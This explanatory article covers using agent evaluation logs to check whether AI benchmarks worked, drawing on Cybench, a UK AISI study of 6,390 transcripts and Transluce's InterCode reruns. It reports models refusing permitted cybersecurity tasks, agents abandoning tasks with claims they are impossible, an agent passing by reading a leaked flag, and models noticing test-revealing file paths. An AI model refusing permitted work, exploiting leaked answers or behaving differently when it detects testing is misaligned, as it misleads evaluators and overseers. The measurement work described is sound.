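# Using evaluation logs to check whether an AI evaluation worked as intended

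## What evaluation logs record, and the two questions they can answer

In an AI evaluation, researchers give an AI system a set of tasks, grade the results and report a score, usually the share of tasks the system got right. A benchmark is a published set of tasks with its grading rules. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers use them to guess what the model could do for them.

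Many current evaluations test agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, in a loop, choosing each step until it stops or reaches a limit. A run is one attempt by one model at one task, and some runs last thousands of steps. The score shows only whether the run passed or failed. The testing software records the steps in a log during the run. Researchers read logs to learn how a model behaves and to check whether the test itself worked, meaning that the tasks were solvable, the tools ran, the agent had no access to the answers, and correct work was graded as correct.

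### One run, from instructions to grade

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses Cybench as its running example. Cybench is a cybersecurity benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must find a hidden string, the flag. The agent attempted each task ten times, for a total of 400 runs. It worked inside a container (a sealed-off software environment) with the Kali Linux operating system, a Bash command line and a Python interpreter. It could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and submit any number of flags.

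*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the log of one such run into inputs, execution and outputs.

The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts. On Cybench, they are the challenge text, a system prompt, and descriptions of the Bash and Python tools. They come partly from the benchmark and partly from the scaffold (the prompts, tools and control loop around the model). The company that serves the model may also add instructions. It can therefore take some effort to work out afterwards exactly what the agent saw.

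Execution is a loop in which the model calls tools and receives their results. Suppose the model tries to find out which services a server offers. It writes some reasoning and then a tool call, such as a Bash command that starts a network scanner. The harness (the software that presents tasks, hosts the agent, records the run and passes the result to the grader) runs the command in the container and returns whatever the terminal printed, which could be a list of open ports or "command not found". That text goes into the model's next step, and the loop continues until the model finishes or hits a limit. The transcript consists of the messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results, in order.

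The outputs are the final submission and its grading. If the submission is a flag, the grader only has to compare two strings. On other benchmarks, it runs a suite of software tests or uses another language model to judge the submission. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rules and decision alongside the submission, because graders can introduce errors. A model can give different verdicts on the same work, and a strict matching rule can reject a right answer because of its wording.

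How much of this a log holds depends on the software and its settings. Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), stores the task and model configuration, token counts, and any error with its traceback. For every run, it also stores the input, the output, the target answer and the score. UK AISI's manual page *Log Files* advises analysts to check the status field first, because an evaluation that crashed halfway still leaves a log. By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that ended in an error. Keeping them for every call requires turning on fuller logging before the evaluation starts.

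Parts of the log that look like clutter can be important. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures whether agents carry out harmful requests. Researchers noticed only later that its error messages printed a full file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested.

### The primary and the secondary question

Dubois and colleagues distinguish the primary question an evaluation sets out to answer from a secondary question that supports the answer. Their examples of a primary question include "Can the agent solve a coding challenge?" Their example of a secondary question is "Can I trust that the evaluation worked as intended?" Logs can help answer both. They asked the secondary question about Cybench because scores were lower than expected, and they wanted to know why before drawing any conclusion about the model. In *Analyzing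 Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly recommends AI tools that read transcripts to help evaluators detect more measurement problems.

The secondary question has to be answered first, because a score doesn't show why a run passed or failed. For an agent to pass legitimately, the instructions must tell it what the grader will check, the tools must run, the model must have the skill, and the grader must recognise a correct result. If any one of these is missing, the run fails, and the score is the same whichever it was. A pass can also mislead, since an agent that finds the answer in a stray file needs none of the skill. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise researchers to deal with problems in the environment first, because the score alone can't separate the effect of those problems from the effect of the model's ability. *Engineering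 Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book on how to evaluate and run coding agents, gives the same advice about single failures. A broken dependency, a permission mismatch or an erratic test can make a correct action look like a mistake.

Evaluators who check the logs for flaws only after finishing an evaluation may have to discard results. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested agents on TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with a scaffold from the benchmark's official repository. The scaffold put worked examples into the prompt, and some of them were actual questions from the benchmark. The team discovered this through log analysis after finishing its evaluations of the agent and had to drop the scaffold from its results.

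If a test's faults affect every model equally, the ranking of models may still be right even where the scores are wrong. The best evidence on this comes from *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that its makers had put through human review and attempts at exploitation before release. The audit used the task files, transcripts of earlier runs, users' complaints and a fresh run of each task's reference solution, and it found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. The researchers repaired these tasks and then ran 19 agents on the old and new versions of the benchmark.

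The reply is about half right. The two rankings correlate at 0.958, where 1 would mean the same order, so the overall order changed little. But individual scores shifted by up to 12 percentage points and agents moved by up to three places, so the high correlation is little help in deciding which of two neighbouring agents is better. The faults did not affect all agents equally, because 19 of the 28 faulty tasks were hard ones. Strong agents gained from the repairs, while the two weakest agents, which rarely solve hard tasks, ended up slightly lower than before.

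### Internal validity, external validity and safety

Internal validity, a term Kirgis and colleagues take from measurement theory, is the degree to which a score reflects the ability the test was built to measure. An evaluation worked as intended if its internal validity is high, meaning that agents with high scores have the ability and agents with low scores lack it.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, break this down into two conditions. Task validity holds if an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity holds if the grader reports success if and only if the agent has succeeded. Each "if and only if" can fail in either direction, which is why faults can push a score up as well as down:

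| | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity fails | a shortcut lets the agent through without the skill | the task is impossible, whatever the agent's skill |
| Outcome validity fails | the grader accepts wrong work | the grader rejects correct work |

There are real cases for every cell. KernelBench, which asks models to write fast code for graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where a submitted program could read them. Researchers at the non-profit Transluce found that the standard scaffold for a cybersecurity test lacked some Python packages. According to Kirgis and colleagues, performance rose by 10% once the researchers installed them. Terminal-Bench had grading errors in both directions. On five of its tasks, agents had passed at most 15% of the time, although they had often submitted valid solutions. After repairs, mostly to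 the grading code, they passed more than half the time. On some other tasks, repairs removed credit that agents had not earned, and pass rates fell. In the benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined, faults distorted measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

A score can be internally valid but have low external validity, which is the degree to which a correctly measured ability carries over to real use. Kirgis and colleagues cite work by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, on SWE-bench, where agents repair bugs in real software projects. METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed. Many of the rejected solutions worked, but their code was hard to read or broke the project's conventions. The grading worked as intended, but a software company that read the pass rate as the share of usable patches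 would have overestimated that share.

The safety of the agent's actions is also a separate matter. Two agents can both score zero on a coding task, one because of a small syntax error and the other because it deleted an entire branch of the repository. Their logs differ greatly, and so does the risk of giving each agent access to a company's code, but these differences don't show that the test is faulty.

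### An invented example: 100 runs, 20 of them faulty

Finding a fault in the logs does not necessarily tell us what the right score is, as the following example with invented numbers shows.

An agent makes 100 runs and passes 40, so the reported score is 40%. Someone then reads the logs. In 5 of the 40 passes the agent had come across a leaked answer. In 15 of the 60 failures it needed a tool that the container lacked. That leaves 80 sound runs, of which 35 passed. What is the score now? It depends on what one does with the other 20 runs:

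| Treatment of the 20 faulty runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as graded | 40/100 | 40% |
| Drop all of them | 35/80 | 43.75% |
| Count the 5 leaked passes as failures, drop the other 15 | 35/85 | 41.2% |
| Count all of them as failures | 35/100 | 35% |
| Count all of them as passes | 55/100 | 55% |

The 43.75% figure is the pass rate on the sound runs. It matches the pass rate on the whole test only if the faulty runs would otherwise have passed at about the same rate. There is usually reason to doubt this, because missing tools affect the tasks that need them. If all 15 blocked runs came from network forensics tasks, for example, excluding them would remove network forensics from the test, and 43.75% would be the pass rate on a different and perhaps easier test.

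Without that assumption, the logs support only a range. The result would be 35% if the agent would have failed all 20 faulty runs under proper conditions, and 55% if it would have passed them all. In general, with *N* runs, *F* of them faulty, and *P* passes among the sound ones, the result of a fault-free test lies between *P*/*N* and (*P* + *F*)/*N*. The width of the range is *F*/*N*, the share of faulty runs. Chance adds further uncertainty. With 80 independent runs, the standard error of a pass rate near 44% is about 5.5 percentage points.

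Closer reading can supply hints. An agent that had already extracted the encrypted flag when the decoding program turned out to be missing was probably near success. But the log cannot contain what would have happened next. (Nor does a leaked answer prove that the agent could not have solved the task without it.)

Evaluators still have to choose how to treat faulty runs, and their software leaves the choice to them. According to UK AISI's command reference *inspect log*, Inspect has one command that excludes chosen runs from a finished log's metrics and another that scores them as empty attempts. In the 20-run example, excluding the faulty runs gives a pass rate of 43.75%, while scoring them as empty attempts gives 35% if empty attempts count as failures. The choice hardly matters when few runs are faulty. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, reports that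 11 of the 2,073 runs in its additional experiments still had no score after runtime failures. No treatment of those 11 could change the pass rate across all 2,073 runs by much more than half a percentage point.

A better remedy is to fix the fault and run the task again. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, does this. Its main panel has 768 scored runs. Another 341 runs got no score because the connection to the model failed permanently (215), the infrastructure cancelled them (108) or they had runtime errors (18). A continuation or a new run filled each slot.

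A faulty task is harder to fix than a dropped connection, because the repair can change what the task measures. Buchanan and colleagues found that some of the fixes users had proposed for Terminal-Bench addressed the cause, while others only loosened a text pattern in the grader until the symptom went away. When a sound repair made a task easier or harder, they documented the change and did not adjust the task to restore its old pass rate. A rerun after such a repair therefore gives a trustworthy score for the repaired test, but someone has to check the repair to know how close that test is to the one the designers intended.

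### Whose failure was it?

The example depends on being able to tell a faulty run from a sound one, which is often possible. Dubois and colleagues list "command not found" errors and connection timeouts among the signs of a problem with the environment, and syntax errors in tool calls among the signs of a problem with the agent. The evaluation is at fault if a program the task requires is missing, but if the program is installed and the model misspells the command, the mistake is the model's and the failure should count.

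Even here, the error message alone does not show what caused the failure. A shell prints "command not found" for both a missing program and a misspelt name, so the reader has to check what the container held. Agents also break their own environments. The annotation guide in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) describes an agent that fills the disk with its own log files and later cannot save its work. A full disk on a machine that someone else manages would be an external problem, but here the agent caused it, and the evidence may appear hundreds of steps before the error. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that administer computer infrastructure, makes this distinction in its scoring. If the environment fails to start, the attempt is not scored and the agent gets a new one. Once work has begun, any damage the agent does counts against it, so that it cannot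 get another attempt by breaking the environment.

In harder cases, everyone agrees on what happened, but the label still depends on what the test is meant to measure. Refusals are the clearest example. In its guidelines for drawing out a model's full abilities, METR (2024) classes ethical refusals as "spurious" failures, along with software bugs, and tells evaluators to fix them and rerun, patch over them, or count the run as a success. The guidelines are for measuring dangerous abilities, and a refusal is weak evidence of what the model could do if misused, because a little further training would probably remove it. But if the test is meant to measure whether the model as sold will help an attacker, refusals are part of what is being measured, and rerunning until they disappear would make the result invalid. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had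 not yet run a full evaluation using them.

The same purpose explains another of METR's rules. Evaluators should not use their discretion over excluding or rerunning runs to lower the total score, and METR treats a marked drop as a sign of gaming. This is a sensible precaution in case a laboratory wants its model to look harmless. In the invented example, however, it is right to take back the five leaked passes, even though this lowers the score. When a model seems to have memorised a task, METR requires specific evidence before anyone excludes a high-scoring task.

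Limits on tokens and time raise the same difficulty. Kirgis and colleagues write that if a benchmark is meant to measure an agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, a tight token budget that cuts the agent off threatens internal validity. If it is meant to measure one particular combination of model, scaffold and budget, the cut-off is part of what is being tested, and the only doubt is whether the result carries over to other settings. On the repaired Terminal-Bench, more than half of all failed runs ended in a timeout. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, one scaffold beat another by about 20 percentage points under the standard time limit. Most of that gap vanished when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, so the standard limit had made a slower scaffold look less capable.

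Benchmark makers disagree about such cases. When a program runs out of memory, *Accelerate Bench* counts it as the agent's failure. Buchanan and colleagues first check whether the reference solution fits into the memory. If it barely fits, they blame the task and raise the limit to at least one and a half times what that solution and the grading code need. The two policies are compatible, but only the second includes a check that the limit was fair. The disagreement over answer formats is clearer. METR considers a model's failure to follow simple formatting spurious and says evaluators should fix it, while Zhu and colleagues call it a true failure if the instructions stated the format.

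Leaving such decisions to general good sense doesn't help much either. *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, reports a run that ended because the model provider's mandatory content filter reacted to a password and some security-test wording on the screen. According to the study, this was not a failure of the agent. That is surely right if the test is meant to measure the model's skill at using a computer, but a customer who buys the model together with its filter might disagree.

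Saying that an evaluation "worked as intended" therefore means little until someone writes down what was intended. Kirgis and colleagues ask for a clearly specified target, necessary and sufficient conditions for success, and a stable environment that is fair to the agent on a common-sense reading of the task. In practice, a reader of logs needs four things in writing: the skill being tested, the means the agent may use, the tools and resources that must work, and what counts as success. Without the second and third, readers can't tell whether an agent that searched the web for a solution cheated or did legitimate research, and they can dispute whether any timeout was a fault in the evaluation.

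*RoadmapBench* (2026), a benchmark of large software upgrades, shows how such a specification can be used. Experts read transcripts and test results and assign each failure to the task or to the model. A failure goes to the task if, for example, the grader requires behaviour that isn't in the instructions, or if the tests are stricter than the instructions warrant. Two readers have a fair chance of agreeing because they are comparing the tests with the written instructions. The grader for the Terminal-Bench task *query-optimize*, for instance, required the agent to leave a database file unchanged to the last byte, but this requirement was missing from the instructions. Buchanan and colleagues kept the requirement and added it to the instructions, so a failure caused by altering the file now goes to the model rather than the task.

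## Refusals and broken tools: the UK AI Security Institute's 6,390 transcripts

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (Wynne and Ududec, October 2025) reports how refusals and idle tools affected one of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) own cybersecurity tests. AISI ran agents built on nine models against 71 private capture-the-flag tasks, from novice to expert level. Each model attempted each task ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. The models came from two developers, which AISI calls A and B, and were released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each developer's models are numbered from oldest to newest, A1 to A4 and B1 to B5.

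### The test and its headline score

All the agents used ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. If the model writes a message without a tool call, the scaffold inserts a stock prompt to continue. At each step, the model's input includes its earlier tool results and commentary (the text it writes outside its hidden reasoning) but not its earlier reasoning.

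The agents worked in an isolated Linux environment with five tools: Python, a Bash command line, a disassembler and a decompiler (both for studying compiled programs), and a tool for submitting flags. A run ended when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window (the amount of text the model can process at once) or used 2.5 million tokens. Agents could submit any number of wrong flags.

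AISI's headline figure, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts, rose with release date. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks, two to four times as many as models from early 2024. On its own, this suggests that hacking skill improved steadily and that the tasks a model never solved were too hard for it.

AISI staff first read a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks, looking for bugs and for models that seemed to work below their ability. They then counted messages, message types and tool calls across the whole set, and searched transcripts for fixed phrases. Finally, they had GPT-4.1 read the commentary in a small subset of runs, one message at a time, and mark whether each message contained a given statement, such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided". This cost about £30 per statement for 90 failed runs, which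 helps explain why AISI didn't apply it to all 6,390 transcripts.

### Hard refusals

Model B4 had the worst problem. About 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and in these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually submitted these refusals through the flag-submission tool. The scaffold replied that the submission was incorrect, and the model refused again. B4 called the tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt.

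AISI wanted to know what the models could do, so this is a fault in its evaluation, and AISI calls it a serious one. B4 did not attempt the task in at least 30% of its runs, and the pass rate includes those runs as failed attempts at hacking.

How much the refusals lowered B4's headline score depends on how they were spread across tasks. Suppose B4 solves a task one time in five when it tries. Ten real attempts would give it an 89% chance of at least one success. If it refuses three of the ten, the chance falls to 79%, and if it refuses all ten, the chance is zero. Evenly spread refusals would therefore have lowered B4's score fairly little, while concentrated refusals could have left it with no real attempts at about 21 of the 71 tasks. There is slight evidence that they were concentrated. AISI plotted one B4 run from each of ten tasks that no model solved, and B4 hardly used Bash or Python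 in seven of those runs, though ten runs are too few to tell.

B5's case is less clear. According to the full account, 10% of its transcripts contain a stock refusal and 31% contain a usage-policy warning from the developer. AISI's shorter *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* attributes these figures to two different agents and omits B4's 30%, but the full account is more detailed and probably more reliable here. A warning in a transcript doesn't show that it stopped the agent, and B5 still solved 55% of the tasks. Without the developer's safeguards, the model could solve at least that many, but the true figure is unknown. For the service as sold, 55% may be about right.

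### Agents that gave up

Models A1, B2 and B3 usually started work and then stopped. They produced a statement that the task was impossible, a request for help, or instructions for a user who wasn't there. AISI calls this an eventual soft refusal. On ten unsolved tasks, such statements appeared in 20–60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3. AISI's shorter summary gives a figure of about 30% of messages for several agents. Both figures are shares of messages within selected failed runs, so they can't be compared with B4's 30%, which is a share of all its runs.

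Giving up coincided with gaps in tool use. The median commentary message from A1, B2 and B3 was nearly 1,000 characters long, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. The three models' messages tended to get longer as a run went on, and gaps in Bash and Python use appeared where the messages were long.

The models may have lacked the skill for these tasks, as a bare pass rate would suggest, but the transcripts leave other explanations open. The models may have lacked persistence, or the stock "carry on" message may have been too weak to keep them working. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. A1 gave up on one because, it wrote, it had no access to the program it was supposed to reverse-engineer. This could be a mistake by the model or an accurate bug report. A1's claim would be hard to believe if another model had solved the same task in the same environment, but AISI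 studied this behaviour most closely on tasks that no model solved. The cause of the soft refusals will therefore stay unclear until someone checks whether the tasks can be solved, for example by running a reference solution.

The newest models, A4 and B5, produced almost none of these statements. For B5, this is weaker evidence than it seems because more than 75% of its commentary messages were empty, and AISI instructed the scanner to mark empty messages as not containing the statement.

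### Tools that worked but sat idle

The "tool use faults" that AISI reports arose mainly because some models didn't call tools when they should have. AISI had told the models to call a tool on every turn, but B1, B2 and B3 did so in fewer than 75% of their messages. AISI's summary gives rates under 50% for two agents. Each message without a tool call triggered another "carry on" prompt, which used up tokens and cluttered the context window. AISI found little wrong with the tools themselves. Every model called every tool at least once, and a negligible number of calls failed because the scaffold couldn't parse them.

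If the goal were to test these models in this scaffold, ignoring a plain instruction would count as the models' own failure. But AISI wanted to know what the models could do, and it thinks a better prompt might have raised the rates. It did not test this, so it is unclear whether the low rates reflect the models' capability. The pass rate does not show that the models were idle for much of the time.

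The tool-call rate can also mislead on its own. B4's rate was close to 100% because it used the submission tool to refuse, so anyone who looked only at tool-call rates would have mistaken it for one of the more compliant models.

AISI set reasoning to "high" for every model that had the option and allowed 4,096 reasoning tokens per message. B4 and B5 spent about as many tokens on reasoning as on output, while A3 and A4 hardly used the reasoning mode. It is also unclear whether A4 would have solved more than 55% of the tasks if it had reasoned more.

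Some of the failures AISI found seem to come from the models themselves. A4 switched back and forth between approaches, B1 got stuck repeating tool calls, and B2 and B3 became less coherent as their runs went on. A pass rate correctly counts these as failures, but it doesn't distinguish them from B4's refusals.

### Why a count of errors doesn't show the cause

AISI writes that it can't tell from its data whether the models would have solved more tasks without the refusals and tool-calling problems. The data are observational, meaning that AISI examined completed runs and didn't change anything to test the effect. Checking whether an error is more common in failed runs than in successful ones might help, but such a comparison can easily be misleading.

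One reason is length, since transcripts with fewer than 100 messages in AISI's data were mostly successes and most failures were longer. If a harmless error has a 0.5% chance of appearing in any given message, it will appear in about 22% of runs with 50 messages and 92% of runs with 500. Failed runs would therefore contain the error far more often, even though it never caused a failure. Difficulty has a similar effect, because an agent stuck on a hard task tries more programs and is more likely to try one that isn't installed.

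A better test is to fix the suspected fault, change nothing else, and run the same model on the same tasks again. The tasks are then equally hard in both sets of runs, and the length of a run can't affect whether a program was installed before the run began. If the pass rate rises by more than chance would explain, the fix caused the rise.

### Transluce's repair of InterCode

Transluce had done this in March 2025 with Docent, a tool that uses language models to summarise and search transcripts. Docent also saves snapshots of the agent's environment, so that a user can change one step and let the agent continue from there. In *Introducing Docent*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used it on InterCode, a set of capture-the-flag tasks below university level. They ran GPT-4o five times on each of 79 tasks, and it passed 68.6% of the time. Their study also included the professional-level Cybench,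 but the missing packages were in InterCode.

The transcripts contained calls to programs that the container lacked. The researchers installed missing tools, including exiftool, which reads the hidden data in image files, tshark, which analyses network traffic, and several Python libraries for cryptography and image processing. GPT-4o's pass rate then rose by 9.4 percentage points to 78%, which is the 10% gain that Kirgis and colleagues mention. That is about 37 more passes in 395 runs, and it eliminated about three in ten of GPT-4o's failures. The gain is roughly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck.

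The packages may not explain the whole gain. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*, a short announcement, attributes it to "simply adding those packages", but according to the full report, the researchers also switched on network access, which the container had blocked. At least one task required the agent to download a program, and GPT-4o solved that task reliably with the network on. The two changes together caused the rise, and only separate reruns could show how much each contributed. Network access can also let an agent look up solutions, and at least one InterCode task has a published write-up. The two scores don't show whether any of the new passes came from looking up solutions.

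Even so, the experiment shows that the original score understated what GPT-4o could do with the right tools. This was a fault in the evaluation, and AISI's checks would not necessarily have found a similar one in its own test, because a Bash call can go through and still return "command not found".

After the repair, GPT-4o never solved 11 of the tasks. Meng and colleagues found that four of them were broken. In one, the answer key contained a badly formatted backslash, so the grader rejected the correct flag. Two required the agent to look at an image, which the scaffold didn't allow. The fourth asked for the registered owner of an internet address, which had changed since the task was written. These cases are a reason to take AISI's soft refusals seriously, because an agent that declares a task impossible may be right if no agent has ever solved it.

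The other seven tasks show that a visible error can mislead readers about why an agent failed. In one, the agent had to find a flag hidden in a disk image and had trouble opening the image. The researchers got the agent to use a different program, which solved that problem but didn't improve the solve rate. The agent succeeded only after they hinted that the flag might be in slack space, the unused space at the end of a file's last block on the disk. The hint supplied part of the skill that the task was testing, so the pass shows that the agent was close to a solution but shouldn't count towards its score.

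Reruns can also test whether a pass was genuine. Researchers using Docent found a Cybench task that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved by reading the flag in a configuration file. A mistake in converting Cybench to AISI's Inspect software had left the flag there, and the maintainers had already fixed it by the time the researchers learned of the cause. When the researchers removed the leaked flag, Claude failed all ten new attempts. The leak therefore likely explains the original pass, although ten failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

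In the experiment closest to AISI's problem, Claude refused to help plagiarise a short story after seeing AgentHarm's error messages, where the revealing file path also contained "harmful_tools". Meng and colleagues shortened the path to "tools" and resumed the run, and Claude then helped. The user's request was the same both times, so the refusal in that transcript depended on a detail of the test software.

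The same approach would work for B4. Dubois and colleagues suggest rerunning the samples in which a model refused. B4 might attempt the tasks if it were given a different prompt or replaced with a version without safety training. If it then solved many of them, the original score understated its ability because of the refusals. If it tried and failed, the original score was close to right, even though it reflected refusals rather than failed attempts. AISI's published data do not show which of the problems could be fixed with a new prompt, a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards) or a different scaffold.

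### Newer models

The AISI figures come from models that are more than a year old, and outsiders can't repeat the study because the tasks are private and the models anonymous. The message-level results are rougher than the counts because AISI checked its scanner only by looking at some of the positive and negative results, and the scanner did not read the models' hidden reasoning.

Later work at AISI suggests that the problem was not limited to these nine models. When Dubois and colleagues investigated their low Cybench scores in 2026, they concluded that refusals were probably affecting the results, and also found models that abandoned tasks and claimed that the challenge was unsolvable or the container faulty. In July 2026, for AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, staff used a language model to scan cybersecurity transcripts from much newer models, including GPT-5.6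 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview, but they were looking for deliberate rule-breaking and did not report refusal or tool-call rates. No title on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 announces a repeat of the 2025 counts, so it is still unclear how often current models refuse or give up in AISI's private tests.

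## Building and testing a scanner: refusals on Cybench

AISI only spot-checked its scanner in the 2025 study, so the scanner's error rate is unknown. A scanner is an automated check that searches logs for a defined event, by matching text or by having a language model read the transcript. Dubois and colleagues describe a seven-step procedure for building a scanner and measuring its errors: define the purpose, prepare a database of logs, explore the logs, refine the question, develop the scanner, validate it, and use the results. Their worked example is a scanner for refusals on Cybench, where scores were unexpectedly low.

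### A low score and a failed keyword search

For quality control, the researchers needed to know the exact test conditions. The agent was given cybersecurity tasks but was not explicitly told that they were part of an evaluation. It had a token limit but no limit on actions or clock time. If a run ended well short of the token limit without solving the task, there had to be another reason, such as a crash or the agent giving up.

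To build the database, the researchers removed empty and incomplete runs, standardized the metadata and checked that each model had the same number of runs on each test. Removing incomplete runs makes sense for counting refusals, because you can't tell whether an agent would have refused if its run crashed at the third step. But anyone checking whether an evaluation worked should count the incomplete runs before removing them, since crashes may be the fault they are looking for.

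The next step was to read some transcripts by hand. Nobody can read them all, so Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing some at random and others that look unusual. If an agent passes after very few steps, it may have found a shortcut. If it solves hard tasks but fails easy ones, it may have been given a broken task. The researchers read low-scoring Cybench runs and found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.

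They then tried to count such cases with a simple text search of the agent's messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but when the researchers reviewed the results by hand, they saw that it missed many ways of refusing. Models used varied language, especially across model generations, and some refused clearly without using any obvious keyword. As an invented example, the search would miss an agent that writes "I will leave the exploitation to a qualified professional".

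A search like this can also raise false alarms. As part of solving a cybersecurity task, an agent might write that a function is dangerous because it doesn't check the length of its input.

Keyword searches work when a model always refuses in the same way. For example, a search for "sorry" would have found nearly all of B4's long refusal runs in AISI's earlier study. They are riskier for comparing models, because a model that refuses in unusual words will appear more compliant than one that apologises.

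After this exploration, the researchers could narrow their question from whether to trust the evaluation to whether task failures were due to refusals. They also named the signals to look for. A direct refusal contains explicit language such as "I'm not able to", while in an indirect refusal the agent evades the topic or does something else. A scanner can answer only part of this question, because showing that refusals caused the failures requires a rerun, like Transluce's on InterCode.

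### Four labels for refusals

The researchers had a language model read each transcript and choose one of four labels:

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| No refusal | The agent makes an earnest attempt at the task |
| Partial refusal | The agent refuses to some extent but still makes meaningful progress |
| Indirect refusal | The agent avoids the task without openly refusing |
| Critical refusal | The agent keeps refusing and never attempts the task |

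A simpler yes-or-no label would not have distinguished an agent that hesitated once and then solved the task from one that never started. The distinction matters for the score because a run with a critical refusal contains no information about hacking skill.

The scanner read whole transcripts because some models refuse at the start and comply later. Stopping at the first refusal would have saved compute but mislabelled those transcripts. Other events can be detected with much less context. For example, "command not found" appears in a single tool result, so a text pattern applied only to tool results is enough.

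The "partial refusal" label can cover both refusals that determine the score and refusals that don't affect it. Suppose an agent works on a task for 200 steps and then declines to run the final exploit. The refusal isn't critical, because the agent attempted the task, and "partial refusal" seems to fit, because the agent made progress. But the agent failed the task because it refused.

The researchers first ran the scanner on ten transcripts, then on ten more. They noticed that the scanner model sometimes continued the cybersecurity exercise instead of grading the transcript, so they rewrote the prompt to make the context clear. Dubois and colleagues advise developers to mark where the transcript begins and ends and to state that the scanner's job is to grade it. Scanner models can also refuse to analyse a transcript, which seems a particular risk when the transcripts are full of attack code.

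The scanner also had to explain its label and cite the messages that supported it. Dubois and colleagues recommend this because scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. A person can check the cited messages to see whether the agent refused. This helps identify false alarms, but not refusals the scanner missed, because those have no citations.

### Comparing the scanner with a human reader

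To validate a scanner, researchers label a set of transcripts by hand and compare its labels with theirs. Precision is the share of flagged logs that truly contain the event. Recall is the share of logs containing the event that the scanner flags. F1 combines them into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 if the scanner makes no mistakes, and it is low if either precision or recall is low. A scanner that flags every log has perfect recall, but its F1 will be low if the event is rare.

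For the refusal scanner, Dubois and colleagues report an F1 of 0.998 on whether a refusal occurred and an accuracy of 99.0% on the four labels. These scores are high, but the paper's account of them is inconsistent. They describe an evaluation of 400 runs on 40 tasks, but a database of 1,247 transcripts from four models and 15 challenges. They say they checked that each model had the same number of runs, but 1,247 isn't divisible by four. They say they hand-labelled 25% of the dataset, which would be about 312 transcripts, but validated the scanner on 400. They name GPT-5 as the scanner model, but give Sonnet 4's scores in the next sentence. The figures are best read as an illustration of the method.

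Even taken at face value, these figures would leave some doubt about false alarms. If the validation set had 400 transcripts and F1 treats a refusal as the event, a value of 0.998 means the scanner made exactly one mistake and correctly found at least 200 refusals. At most 200 transcripts, then, had no refusals. Even if the scanner raised no false alarms on those, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. That rate would matter little on a test where half the runs contain refusals, but it matters a great deal when the scanner is looking for rare events.

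The choice of 25% also has little to do with the precision of the result, which depends on how many transcripts with a refusal, and how many without one, a person has labelled. A quarter of a small dataset may contain only a handful of refusals. Dubois and colleagues say they found it difficult to decide on a size and based theirs on METR's work. METR had reviewed 2,690 of 10,919 transcripts (24.6%) by hand.

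One researcher labelled the validation set, reasoning that refusals are relatively objective. This is reasonable when a model repeats "I can't comply", but less so when a refusal is indirect and the reader has to judge whether the agent is avoiding the task. For subjective labels, Dubois and colleagues recommend several readers. Ideally, these readers don't see the scanner's labels or know what result the researcher hopes for, because a reader who knows the scanner flagged a transcript may look for reasons to agree. Researchers who check their own scanners should at least shuffle the transcripts.

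When the researchers reviewed the validation results, they found the agents that abandoned tasks as unsolvable without spending many tokens on them. They extended the definition of indirect refusal to include such agents and ran the scanner again. They write that this helped them distinguish kinds of non-compliance, but they give no new F1 or accuracy, so the published scores appear to be for the earlier definition. Kirgis and colleagues advise researchers to test the final rubric (the written rules for assigning labels) on transcripts not used to refine it, which would have required a new set of transcripts for the revised scanner.

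The wider definition helps find runs where the agent hardly tried, but it also puts disguised refusals, lack of persistence and accurate reports of broken tasks under one label. Someone has to check the task before acting on the label, because a disguised refusal calls for a different prompt or model, while a broken task needs repair. In one example of an agent giving up, METR (2025) notes that the agent had used only 50.2% of its tokens and that other models and humans had completed the task. If they worked in the same environment, the task was possible.

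The scanner also needs to be revalidated whenever its model changes, because different models may apply the same rubric and prompt differently. The confusion over the scanner model therefore matters, since a validation score from Sonnet 4 would not carry over to GPT-5.

In the last step, the researchers used the labels to count each model's refusals. They also suggest testing whether some tasks trigger more refusals than others. They don't report a rerun, so their example doesn't show how much higher the scores would have been without the refusals.

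### Why rare events need a stricter scanner

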